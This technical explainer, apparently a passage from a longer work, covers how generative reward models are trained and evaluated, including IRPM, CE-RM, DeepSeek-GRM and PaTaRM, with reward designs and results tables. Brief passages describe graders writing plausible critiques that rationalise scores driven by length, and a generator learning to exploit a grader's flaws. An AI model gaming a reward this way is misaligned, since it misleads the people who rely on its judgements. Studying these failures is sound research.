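The two forms are equal because log sigmoid(−*g*) is log sigmoid(*g*) minus *g*. The first term on the right is the Bradley-Terry loss with *g* in place of the score gap, and the second penalizes confidence. The total is lowest when *g* is 2.2, as it is for a scalar model with the same smoothing.

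Although the two kinds of model use the same loss, a scalar model scores each response separately, while both of GRAM's logits depend on both responses. GRAM can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible when each response has its own score.

The results for the versions based on Llama 3.1 8B show how much each part contributes:

| Model | Held-out pairs from the training source | RewardBench |
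|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, Bradley-Terry loss | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Generative judge, labels only | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Generative judge with label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
| GRAM, both stages | 70.4% | 85.1% |

Label smoothing on its own added only 0.7 points on RewardBench, and adding the first stage raised the score by another 4.4, although Wang and colleagues call smoothing critical. On a smaller test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, smoothing alone lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Smoothing may matter more when combined with the first stage.

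The first stage also reduced the number of labels needed for a new task. With 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, a reward model without this stage reached 56.5% accuracy, while GRAM reached 71.6%. GRAM still reached 67.4% when the first stage contained no summaries.

To score a single response, Wang and colleagues have the model compare it with a reference response in both orders, then average the two probabilities that the scored response wins. If the reference is weak, almost every response beats it and gets a score near 1. GRAM-R² (2025), a later model from the same group, learns through self-training to write its reasoning before the verdict.

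### What replaced the 2024 methods

*Generative Verifiers* and *Generative Reward Models* showed that ordinary language-model training could produce a competitive grader. Text judges already existed by then; Song and colleagues cite Auto-J, from 2023, which learned to score single responses by imitating stronger models. Many newer graders learn by reinforcement learning on their own critiques, often starting from a model that already reasons before it answers.

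IRPM uses no example critiques. Its 8-billion-parameter version judges each response once and scores 85.7% on RewardBench. The DPO judge from 2024, which compared responses directly and voted over 32 samples, scored 81.9%. IRPM's base model, Qwen3-8B, already scored 80.5% before this training, so the newer method explains only part of the difference.

Supervised training is still in use. In *RRC*, published in August 2026, Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained pairwise judges on the reasons HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for their choices. They also documented a problem with turning such judgements into scores.

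### Why probabilities bunch at the extremes

Wang and colleagues trained a pointwise grader on HelpSteer3 to write a critique and then a label such as 1, 2 or 3. They used the probability of the positive label as the score. (They don't explain how they derived labels for single responses from HelpSteer3's comparisons.) The scores fell mostly at the two ends of the range:

| Probability of the positive label | Share of scores |
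|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 46.0% |

The paper's explanation is that the critique usually determines the label. After a sentence like "The note ignores the requested length and is tactless", a high label would contradict the text, so the model gives it a probability close to 0. The probability therefore measures how clearly the critique implies a label and indicates little about how good the response is.

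If these scores were paired at random, about 39% of pairs would have both scores in the same extreme band. The share is probably higher for two responses to the same prompt, because they are often of similar quality. A grader can still rank 0.97 below 0.99, but a difference that small may depend on the wording of a critique's last sentence.

Extreme probabilities can be well calibrated, as when a grader gives 0.98 to responses that people nearly always call good. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the labels were correct in each band, so their figures show low resolution but don't establish whether the grader is overconfident. They also don't give the same grader's distribution without critiques, which would show how much of the bunching the critiques cause.

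Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores can recover some of the missing intermediate scores. Suppose that seven of ten critiques of a response are favourable and lead to a probability of 0.98, while three are unfavourable and lead to 0.03. Each score is extreme, but their average is 0.70, which reflects the grader's uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar average as a reward for reinforcement learning, using a judge that compares each response with a reference. Policies trained on averaged probabilities did slightly worse than those trained with majority voting on all four reported tests, for example 30.1% against 32.8% on AlpacaEval. This suggests that finer scores don't always make a better training signal, though it doesn't show that averaging makes a pointwise grader less accurate. Wang and colleagues prefer to build rewards from rankings.

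Another solution is to keep the critique but produce the score with a scalar output layer. Mahan and colleagues describe *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024) as a hybrid of this kind. This design avoids the bunched label probabilities, but it needs the extra layer and, in that version, critiques from a separate strong model.

### Ties and averaged scores

A grader that writes its score as a number can give two responses the same score. Song and colleagues found that IRPM-Mean-32B, their 32-billion-parameter grader, tied on an average of 8.2% of pairs across five test sets.

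IRPM's scale permits tenths, which gives 101 possible scores, so a shortage of scores can't explain its ties. A grader that chose at random from about 12 equally likely scores would tie on 8.2% of pairs. The comparison is rough, because two responses to the same prompt often deserve similar scores, but the model probably uses a few familiar values, such as 7.5 and 8.0, far more often than others.

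Averaging several sampled scores breaks many ties. Suppose a grader that uses only whole numbers gives note A an 8 in 60% of samples and a 9 in 40%, for an average of 8.4. It gives note C, which is slightly stiffer, an 8 in 80% of samples and a 9 in 20%, for an average of 8.2. The table compares scoring each note once with averaging several scores.

| Samples per response | A scores higher | Tie | C scores higher |
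|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 2 | 46% | 39% | 15% |
| 8 | 73% | 15% | 12% |

Averaging two samples makes the wrong order slightly more common, because some former ties now go to C. With eight samples, A is ahead in nearly three-quarters of cases. Taking the most common score instead would not help, since it is 8 for both notes. The notes differ in how often the grader gives them a 9, and only the average reflects that.

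Averaging two samples reduced IRPM-Mean-32B's tie rate to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. Accuracy also improved. Song and colleagues count a tie as half correct, which is the average result of choosing at random.

| Test | Ties, 1 sample | Ties, 8 samples | Accuracy, 1 sample | Accuracy, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1% | 0.28% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| JudgeBench | 9.0% | 0.30% | 74.6% | 77.7% |
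| RewardBench | 5.0% | 0.13% | 87.3% | 91.2% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 11.3% | 0.89% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Verifiable answers | 10.4% | 0.73% | 70.0% | 77.3% |

The high tie rate, which Song and colleagues name as a key factor in these gains, can't explain all of them. Breaking ties correctly adds only half a point of accuracy for each percentage point of ties. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors and stylistic bias, accuracy rose by 5.2 points. The ties that averaging removed would have added only about 2.4 of those points, even if all of them had gone to the right response. More than half of the gain must therefore come from pairs that a single sample had ranked wrongly.

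On the Arena votes, by contrast, ties fell by more than 10 points but accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. Even if the whole gain came from breaking ties, the averaged scores would have matched the voters on only about two-thirds of the pairs that were no longer tied. Many of those pairs may have been close calls for the voters too.

Taking eight samples means generating eight critiques per response. Pairwise judges can similarly use extra samples by taking a majority vote over verdicts. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a vote over 32 samples added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback and 3.8 on RewardBench.

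### Choosing a scale

A finer scale can record smaller differences, but only if the critique gives the model a reason to choose between neighbouring scores. A critique can easily explain why a response deserves 8 rather than 6, but hardly why it deserves 7.4 rather than 7.3. Hu and colleagues chose half points for *CE-RM* because of this kind of mismatch between critique and score.

Half points give 21 possible scores, about a fifth as many as IRPM's scale. This increases the risk of ties within a single sample, but averaging several samples can restore resolution. The average of eight half-point scores moves in steps of one-sixteenth of a point. A difference of that size between two averages reflects a difference between sets of judgements, whereas a tenth of a point in a single judgement may be arbitrary.

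The rubric also affects where scores cluster. In IRPM's rubric, excellent responses score from 8.0 to 10.0 and good ones from 6.0 to 8.0, so a score of 8.0 belongs to both bands. When a response could fit either description, the model can give it an 8.0 without choosing between them. Bands that don't overlap would remove this ambiguity, but they would also force the model to choose a band for borderline responses.

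### Does the critique determine the score?

A critique is useful to a reader only if it reflects what the score is based on. A grader might instead write a plausible critique to fit a score already determined by something like the response's length.

To test the effect of the critique, Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of IRPM to output only a score. Its average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench was 71.6%, compared with 74.0% for the version with critiques. Most of the loss was on JudgeBench, where accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.4%. The critique therefore helps somewhat, but most of the grader's accuracy doesn't depend on it.

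They also asked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to assess 1,000 critiques. On average, the two models rated 95.9% of the critiques as factually correct, 90.3% as covering the important points, and 86.0% as giving reasons relevant to the score. These ratings measure how well the critique and score fit together, so a convincing rationalisation of the score would also do well.

In a third test, GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques without their scores and estimated each score. Its estimates had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.91 with IRPM's actual scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The critiques contain most of the information needed to predict the scores.

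However, that information may come from the critique's overall verdict rather than its detailed reasons. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the critique ends by calling a piece of code "a good and commonly accepted implementation" with only minor room for improvement. The rubric reserves 6 to 8 for good responses with minor issues, so a reader could guess the score of 7.5 from that last sentence alone. The correlation may also be high largely because some responses are very good and others very bad. A harder test would give GPT-5 only the critiques of two responses to the same prompt, with the overall verdicts removed, and ask which response had received the higher score.

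The same observations can also support opposite verdicts. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two animals that live in the ocean. The first answer names two and the second names three. The untrained judge and the DPO judge both mention the number of animals, and both describe the second answer as more detailed. The untrained judge chooses the second answer for its detail, while the DPO judge chooses the first because it follows the instruction. The judges weigh the two points differently, but a reader can see this only from their verdicts, not from their lists of strengths and weaknesses.

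The bunched probabilities in *RRC* suggest that the score usually follows from the written critique. The step from the response to the critique is less certain. A grader that favours long answers may describe a long answer as "thorough" and a short one as "lacking depth", and then score both consistently with those descriptions.

Editing the inputs would test each step separately. A researcher could test the step from critique to score by deleting the objection to the puppy from B's critique and letting the model write a new score. If the score doesn't rise, the objection wasn't affecting it. The researcher could test the step from response to critique by adding a harmless but empty paragraph to a response and checking whether the new critique praises the response's depth. None of Song and colleagues' three tests makes such changes, so they show that IRPM's critiques are informative and mostly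 accurate, but not that the stated reasons produced the scores.

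## Training a generative grader by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a generative grader learns from critiques it writes itself. The grader is the policy, each rollout is one critique with its score, and every rollout needs a reward. Assigning that reward is difficult when the grader scores one response at a time because, as with filtering critiques, a preference label can't show whether a single score is right.

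The common solution is to compare each score with the scores that the same grader gives the other response.

### The win-rate reward

Hu and colleagues use this approach for CE-RM, the grader they published in January 2026. For one preference pair, a training step works as follows:

1. The grader writes several critiques of the chosen response, each ending in a score, and the same number for the rejected response. It never sees the two responses together.
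2. Each score earns a reward equal to the share of the other response's scores that lie on the correct side of it. For the chosen response, the correct side is below its score. For the rejected response, it is above. A tie earns nothing.
3. The algorithm normalises the rewards within each group of critiques. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

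4. The weights change so that critiques with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO limits how far the probabilities can move in one update, and usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose the grader scores A, the chosen note, four times and B, the rejected note, four times:

| Note | Score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
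| A | 7.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A | 8 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A | 6 | 0.25 | −1.63 |
| A | 7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 5.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 7 | 0.5 | −1.41 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The critique that gave A a 6 scored it higher than only one of B's four scores, so training makes that critique much less likely. The critique that gave A a 7 beat three of the four, but beating three is the average for its group, so its advantage is zero.

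If all of A's scores were above all of B's, every reward would be 1 and every advantage 0. The grader would learn nothing more from this pair, however narrow the gap. The rewards would also stay the same if every score dropped by three points, so the comparison, like the Bradley-Terry loss, doesn't determine the level of the scores. Only the rubric and the grader's earlier training do. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a few responses with reliable human scores as anchors.

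### Two simpler rewards

The pointwise version of J1, a family of judges from Meta (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a cruder comparison. It splits each preference pair into two separate scoring tasks and gives a reward of 1 if the two scores are in the right order. If the critiques in the example are matched row by row, A's 6 is compared with B's 7, and both critiques earn 0. If B's 7 were compared with A's 8 instead, both would earn 1. The reward depends on which critiques are matched, while the win rate is less noisy because it averages over all possible matches.

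Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses. The worse response in each pair either answers an altered version of the user's instruction or gets a mathematics problem wrong. They compared pointwise and pairwise judges on verifiable answers, counting a pairwise judge as correct only if it picked the right response whichever one came first. The pointwise judge with 8 billion parameters scored 53.8% and the pairwise one 39.1%. With 70 billion parameters, the scores were 65.0% and 61.2%.

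Much of this advantage comes from the strict measure, which penalises a pairwise judge whenever its verdict depends on the order of the answers. The pairwise judges' ordinary accuracy, averaged over both orders, was 58.8% and 72.6%. The pointwise judges' accuracy was 58.5% and 71.9% if each tie counts as half correct, so the two designs are about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

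*PaTaRM*, from the Chinese company Meituan, compares each score with the other response's average score. In the example, A averages 7.125 and B averages 6.25. A's 6 is below B's average and earns nothing, while A's other three scores earn the full reward. All of B's scores are below A's average, so they all earn the same reward. If each response's critiques form their own group, B's advantages are all zero, and the grader learns nothing from B's 7, which the win rate would have discouraged.

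PaTaRM's reward also depends on the margin, and is 1.2 for margins of up to two points and 1.4 for larger ones. With a constant reward of 1.3, the 8-billion-parameter version collapsed late in training. *PaTaRM* attributes this to the grader earning full reward for tiny margins. The size of the constant can hardly matter, because GRPO's normalisation largely cancels it. The graded reward differs mainly when all scores are already on the correct side. It then still favours critiques with a margin above two points, while a constant reward gives every critique an advantage of zero.

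### CE-RM's shared criteria

Before training CE-RM to write its criteria from the prompt alone, Hu and colleagues tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model, in three ways:

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 responses per prompt) | RewardBench 2 (4 responses) | RM-Bench (6 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None requested | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Written separately for each response | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
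| Shared by all responses to a prompt | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

Sharing the criteria added 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points over writing them separately. Hu and colleagues conclude that shared criteria help more when there are more responses to compare. The tests also differ in difficulty, so the number of responses may not be the only reason the gains differ.

The training data came from Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. A 4-billion-parameter model scored each pair several times, and about 29,000 pairs that it ranked correctly at most 60% of the time were kept. About 12,000 of these were then selected to give a balanced mix of tasks. Qwen3-Max wrote three sets of criteria for each prompt and evaluated each response in a pair three times under each set, which gives nine comparisons per set.

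About 2,200 pairs passed the strictest filters, one of which required all 27 comparisons to put the pair in the correct order. Hu and colleagues took example criteria and evaluations from these pairs for a cold start, a short stage of supervised training. For reinforcement learning, they kept about 5,700 pairs for which at least one set of criteria gave nine correct comparisons.

The number of pairs is small, but filtering 12,000 pairs in this way takes about 216,000 evaluations by a much larger model. The filtering also removes every pair whose label Qwen3-Max could not consistently support under any of its three sets of criteria. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others may be human preferences that differ from Qwen3-Max's judgments.

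During reinforcement learning, CE-RM writes four sets of criteria for each prompt and evaluates both responses twice under each set. This produces 16 evaluations per pair, or 20 texts including the criteria. Each evaluation's score is compared with the other response's two scores under the same set, so its reward can be 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of its four comparisons that are correct. If the eight scores in the condolence example had come from one set, its reward would be 0.75, because A wins 12 of the 16 comparisons.

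CE-RM normalises rewards separately for the criteria, the chosen response's evaluations and the rejected response's evaluations. The mean reward is the same in all three groups as long as the evaluations are correctly formatted, because each group counts the same comparisons. Rewards for the criteria vary less, however, because each set of criteria receives the average reward of its evaluations. If the groups were combined, the larger spread of the evaluation rewards would shrink the advantages of the criteria, and the grader would learn less about writing them.

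### Results for CE-RM and TIR-Judge

Hu and colleagues compared CE-RM, which has 4 billion parameters, with other pointwise graders. These included TIR-Judge (2025), which is trained with reinforcement learning and can run code while judging. The table shows the more accurate of TIR-Judge's two 4-billion-parameter versions.

| Test | CE-RM, one evaluation | CE-RM, average of four | TIR-Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
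|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% | 80.7% |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.6% | 76.3% | 68.3% | 75.9% |
| RM-Bench | 79.8% | 83.2% | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Verifiable answers | 69.7% | 75.0% | 69.8% | 61.9% |
| JudgeBench | 73.7% | 76.3% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| Average | 77.4% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 71.2% |

TIR-Judge matches a single CE-RM evaluation only on verifiable answers, where running code can show whether a response is correct. Hu and colleagues also gave tools to their own grader, which improved on mathematics, code and factual questions but got worse on general chat. None of the five tests consists of votes by ordinary users, so these results show little about how well CE-RM predicts what people like.

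The cold start and reinforcement learning both raised average accuracy on the first three tests, from 72.8% for the base model to 76.5% after the cold start and 81.1% after reinforcement learning. The finished grader reached 80.0% when it used criteria written by the cold-start model instead of its own, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from better evaluations and only about one point from better criteria.

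The scores also became steadier. When each model scored the same response four times with new criteria each time, the standard deviation was about 1.2 points for the base model and about 0.7 for CE-RM. When the criteria stayed the same, CE-RM's standard deviation was about 0.4.

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of texts the grader writes during training:

| Sets of criteria | Evaluations of each response per set | Texts per pair | Average accuracy |
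|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 72.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 74.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 12 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 74.4% |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 75.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 77.4% |

With only one set of criteria, there is no other set to compare it with, so its advantage is always zero and the grader gets no direct signal about its criteria. With four sets and one evaluation per response, the criteria and both evaluations all receive the same reward, 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't show which of them caused a mistake.

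Hu and colleagues conclude that optimising the criteria matters more than adding evaluations, but the table supports this only in part. Going from two sets to four adds 3.3 points when there are two evaluations, while going from one evaluation to two adds 3.8 points when there are four sets.

### DeepSeek-GRM

The AI company DeepSeek avoided the problem of isolated scores by showing the grader all the responses together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter grader. It writes principles for each case, critiques the responses against them, and gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because every response gets its own score, although that score can depend on the other responses.

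Liu and colleagues first tested whether principles help an untrained grader. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. GPT-4o did not benefit from its own principles, scoring 76.1% without them and 75.9% with them. Both models did better when given principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct ranking. Gemma scored 68.0% and GPT-4o scored 77.8%. Selecting these principles required the correct answers, so the result shows that useful principles exist but does not show that a grader can find them unaided.

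The training has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, is supervised training on critiques by an earlier DeepSeek model, which judged each case three times. Liu and colleagues discarded critiques with a wrong ranking and cases the model got right every time. They also collected critiques written when the prompt revealed the best response. In some of these, the model took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. This stage used 186,000 examples of judging and 1.07 million general instructions.

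The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. In each text it writes, the grader scores all the responses, and it receives a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. When there is only one response, its score must match a label of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect to earn the reward of 1. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty for drifting from the starting model had to be strong, because with a weak one the grader tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt.

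Whether a wrong ranking earns −1 or 0 should make no difference under GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so both choices give the same advantages. Whitehouse and colleagues tried both for pairwise J1, and accuracy on a test of 205 pairs was 48.3% without the negative reward and 42.0% with it. If their training followed the standard formula, the difference was due to chance, so small differences between training recipes are weak evidence without repeated runs.

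Liu and colleagues report average accuracy over four sets of tests. Rejective fine-tuning alone reached 68.8%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 69.9%. Without principles, accuracy was 67.5%. Reinforcement learning also helped a model trained only on general instructions, raising its accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%. Leaving the general instructions out of the first stage had a larger effect than any of these changes, lowering that stage's accuracy by 5.5 points.

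### Voting and filtering the votes

DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same responses several times and add up each response's scores. Each run shuffles the responses and can produce different principles. With 32 runs, a response's total can be any whole number from 32 to 320, which makes ties less likely.

Some runs produce poor principles or critiques, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar model to read each critique and predict whether its ranking is correct. The grader then adds up scores only from the half of the runs with the highest predictions.

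| Runs | All votes | Best half of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The gain from voting looks larger in the table than it would be in practice, because the table's single run samples its tokens at random. A grader that always picks the most probable next token scores 69.9%. Using 32 votes adds 1.1 points to that score, and filtering adds another 1.8. Eight filtered runs do better than 32 unfiltered ones, so filtering is a better use of computation than adding votes.

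With 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter grader scored 88.5% on RewardBench, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version judging once (88.4%). Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that voting can replace a larger model. However, the comparison understates the benefit of size, because the larger version was trained on only 50,000 examples of judging and without reinforcement learning.

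Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative graders are slow, which limits their use in large-scale reinforcement learning. They suggest writing the principles in advance and storing them, which would also work for CE-RM's criteria.

### Comparisons with scalar models

*PaTaRM* compares its graders with scalar models trained on the same data:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a grader | 78.1% | 71.0% |
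| Scalar model, 8B | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 84.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a grader | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Scalar model, 14B | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 87.2% | 80.3% |

The scalar models are ahead on RewardBench but far behind on RM-Bench, where they do worse than the language models they were trained from. Preference training seems to have weakened their ability to detect subtle errors, while PaTaRM improved on the base model's ability.

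PaTaRM also handled wrong labels better. When its developers reversed half of the labels at random, the scalar model's performance fell to chance, but PaTaRM recovered after an initial drop. Such labels can't teach the correct ranking, so PaTaRM probably relied on what it had learned in its supervised stage, as *PaTaRM* also suggests.

The comparison at DeepSeek is less favourable to generative graders. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from the same base model on nearly the same preference data:

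| Test | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one run | DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| Verifiable answers | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.3% |

The scalar model predicted people's votes better in one pass than DeepSeek-GRM did with 32 runs and a filter. DeepSeek-GRM's lead on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, comes entirely from the harmlessness questions.

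On the fourth test, RewardBench, the paper reports a score of 81.7% for the scalar model, but the model's scores on the four categories average 87.1%. For another baseline, a pairwise scalar model, the reported score is 87.1% and the category average is 81.7%, so the paper has probably swapped some of its figures. If 87.1% is the correct score for the scalar model, its average over all four tests is 70.0%, about the same as a single run of DeepSeek-GRM (69.9%).

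DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on tasks with verifiable answers rises from 59.8% to 91.6% when the prompt includes the correct answer, so its main weakness on these tasks is working out the answer rather than comparing responses with it.

Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, found that graders trained with GRPO did substantially worse than plain Bradley-Terry models. A pairwise judge based on Qwen2.5-7B reached only 53.7% accuracy on mathematics, where guessing gives 50%. These graders had no supervised training before reinforcement learning, which may have lowered their accuracy. But RM-R1, a published judge that had both, reached only 55.9% even after further training on the same data.

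Feng and colleagues argue that a simple reward for correct order discards what makes the Bradley-Terry loss effective. In their alternative, the grader writes a critique and then answers the question "Is this response good?". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over four critiques. If p₊ is this average for the chosen response and p₋ for the rejected one, the influence of the pair on the update is

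pair weight = p₋ / (p₊ + p₋)

With averages of 0.6 and 0.2, the weight is 0.25. The Bradley-Terry loss gives the same gradient weight when the score gap is log(0.6/0.2) ≈ 1.1, so pairs that the grader still ranks wrongly get the largest weights.

For the chosen response in a pair, the method reinforces critiques that make "Yes" more likely than the other critiques do. If four critiques give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, their shares of the total are 0.38, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.13. The first two exceed an equal share of 0.25, so they become more likely, and the other two become less likely. For the rejected response, critiques with less than an equal share become more likely instead.

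| Method, starting from Llama 3.2 3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 69.2% | 58.7% | 77.2% |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 70.5% | 61.4% | 81.6% |
| The same without the pair weight | 59.1% | 58.5% | 62.1% |

The pair weight accounts for most of the method's success. The win-rate reward has no equivalent weight, because GRPO rescales every pair's rewards to the same spread, whether the grader usually ranks the pair correctly or incorrectly. Hu and colleagues did not train a scalar model on their 5,700 pairs, so it is unclear how much of CE-RM's accuracy comes from reinforcement learning on critiques and how much from its base model and carefully filtered data.

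### Rewarding the critique as well as the score

These rewards all depend on the scores or verdicts, so a poor critique can earn full reward, just as it can pass a filter that checks only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this is worse for pairwise judges than for models solving math problems, because a judge has only two possible verdicts.

To address this, the paper also rewards critiques that resemble those written by people. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model learns to predict this reward for pairs that have only a preference label. Training on the combined reward produced better judges than training on the verdict alone. A judge trained this way still depends on the reasons annotators wrote down, which may leave out part of what influenced their choice.

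## What the reinforcement learning curves of a generative grader show

Unlike the loss curve of a scalar reward model, the loss curve of a generative grader trained with GRPO doesn't show how well the grader fits the labels. GRPO shifts each group's rewards to an average of zero, which keeps the loss near zero whether the grader is good or bad, so developers watch other quantities instead.

| Curve | What it measures | Possible warning sign |
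|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Average reward of the critiques in a batch | It rises while accuracy on new pairs stalls |
| Variance of scores | How widely the grader's scores vary | Steady growth towards the ends of the scale |
| KL divergence | How far the grader's token probabilities have moved from the starting model's | Sudden jumps |
| Entropy | How uncertain the grader is about the next token | A rapid fall to nearly zero |
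| Critique length | Average number of tokens | Growth up to the length limit, or a sudden drop |
| Accuracy at checkpoints | Share of held-out pairs in the right order | A lasting fall |

Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. GRPO learns from differences between critiques of the same response, so it learns little once those critiques are nearly identical.

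### Why mean reward is not accuracy

Mean reward depends on the reward rule as well as the grader. If six of eight critiques reach the correct verdict and a correct verdict earns 1, the mean reward is 0.75 when a wrong verdict earns 0 and 0.5 when it earns −1.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar effect in their pairwise judges, where a bonus raised the reward curve but left the training almost unchanged. A correct verdict earned 1 point, plus a bonus point if most verdicts on the pair were correct in both orders of the responses. When six of eight verdicts are correct, the bonus raises the mean reward from 0.75 to 1.5. It also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages remain 0.58 for a correct verdict and −1.73 for a wrong one.

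Most reward rules also penalise outputs in the wrong format. The curve can therefore rise early in training because the grader has learned to put its score in the right place, even if its scores are no more accurate.

### From the Bradley-Terry formula to five rewards

Song and colleagues presented IRPM at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and compared five reward rules for it. They start from the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes a fixed score for each response. A generative grader's score varies from one critique to the next, so they replace the formula's single probability with an average over sampled scores. If the grader scores the chosen response *G* times (a₁ to a_G) and the rejected one *G* times (b₁ to b_G), the estimate is

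P(chosen preferred) ≈ (1/G²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sigmoid(aᵢ − bⱼ)

This sum contains every comparison between the two groups. Averaging only the comparisons that involve one particular score gives a reward for the critique that produced it, which is the Preference design. The other four designs replace the sigmoid with simpler rules:

| Design | Reward for a score *a* of the chosen response | Reward for a score *b* of the rejected response |
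|---|---|---|
| Preference | Average of sigmoid(a − bⱼ) | Average of sigmoid(aᵢ − b) |
| AUC | Share of the bⱼ below *a* | Share of the aᵢ above *b* |
| Mean | 1 if a > mean of the bⱼ + δ, otherwise −1 | 1 if b < mean of the aᵢ − δ, otherwise −1 |
| Median | The same with the median | The same with the median |
| Interval | 1 if a > upper limit for the bⱼ + δ, otherwise −1 | 1 if b < lower limit for the aᵢ − δ, otherwise −1 |

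AUC is the win-rate reward that CE-RM also uses. The margin δ is zero or more. The limits in the Interval design come from a 95% confidence interval for the other group's mean:

mean ± t × standard deviation / √G

For four scores, *t* is 3.18, so each limit lies about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean.

The next table applies the five rules to the eight scores from the condolence example, with δ = 0. For an even number of scores, IRPM takes the lower of the two middle ones as the median.

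| Note | Score | Preference | AUC | Mean | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 0.76 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 8 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 6 | 0.44 | 0.25 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A | 7 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 6.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average reward | | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

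The same eight scores give an average reward from −0.25 to 0.75 depending on the reward design, so the height of a reward curve doesn't indicate which design produces the better grader.

### The design that collapsed

Song and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter grader with each of the five designs. Four improved on the untrained model. The exception was Preference, the design that follows most directly from the Bradley-Terry formula. The variance of its scores kept growing until training collapsed.

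Their explanation is that the reward keeps increasing with the score gap even when every critique already ranks the responses correctly, and that GRPO's normalisation magnifies small differences in reward.

Suppose the grader gives note A two scores of 7.5 and two of 8, and note B two scores of 5.5 and two of 6. Every comparison is correct, so AUC gives every critique a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0. Under Preference, A's critiques get a reward of 0.85 for a score of 7.5 and 0.90 for a score of 8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and 1, so training pushes A's scores up and, in the same way, B's scores down.

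The pressure need not weaken as the gap widens, even though the sigmoid flattens. If A's scores were 9.5 and 10 and B's were 0 and 0.5, A's rewards would differ only in the fifth decimal place, but the advantages would still be −1 and 1 under the plain GRPO formula.

The AUC run supports the first part of the explanation. AUC makes the same comparisons and uses the same normalisation but ignores the size of the gap, and its training did not collapse. No experiment isolates the effect of normalisation. One could isolate it by retraining the Preference design with rewards that are centred but not divided by their standard deviation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same amplification in image-generator training. When a grader gives similar images nearly equal scores, normalisation exaggerates the differences, and the generator learns to exploit the grader's flaws.

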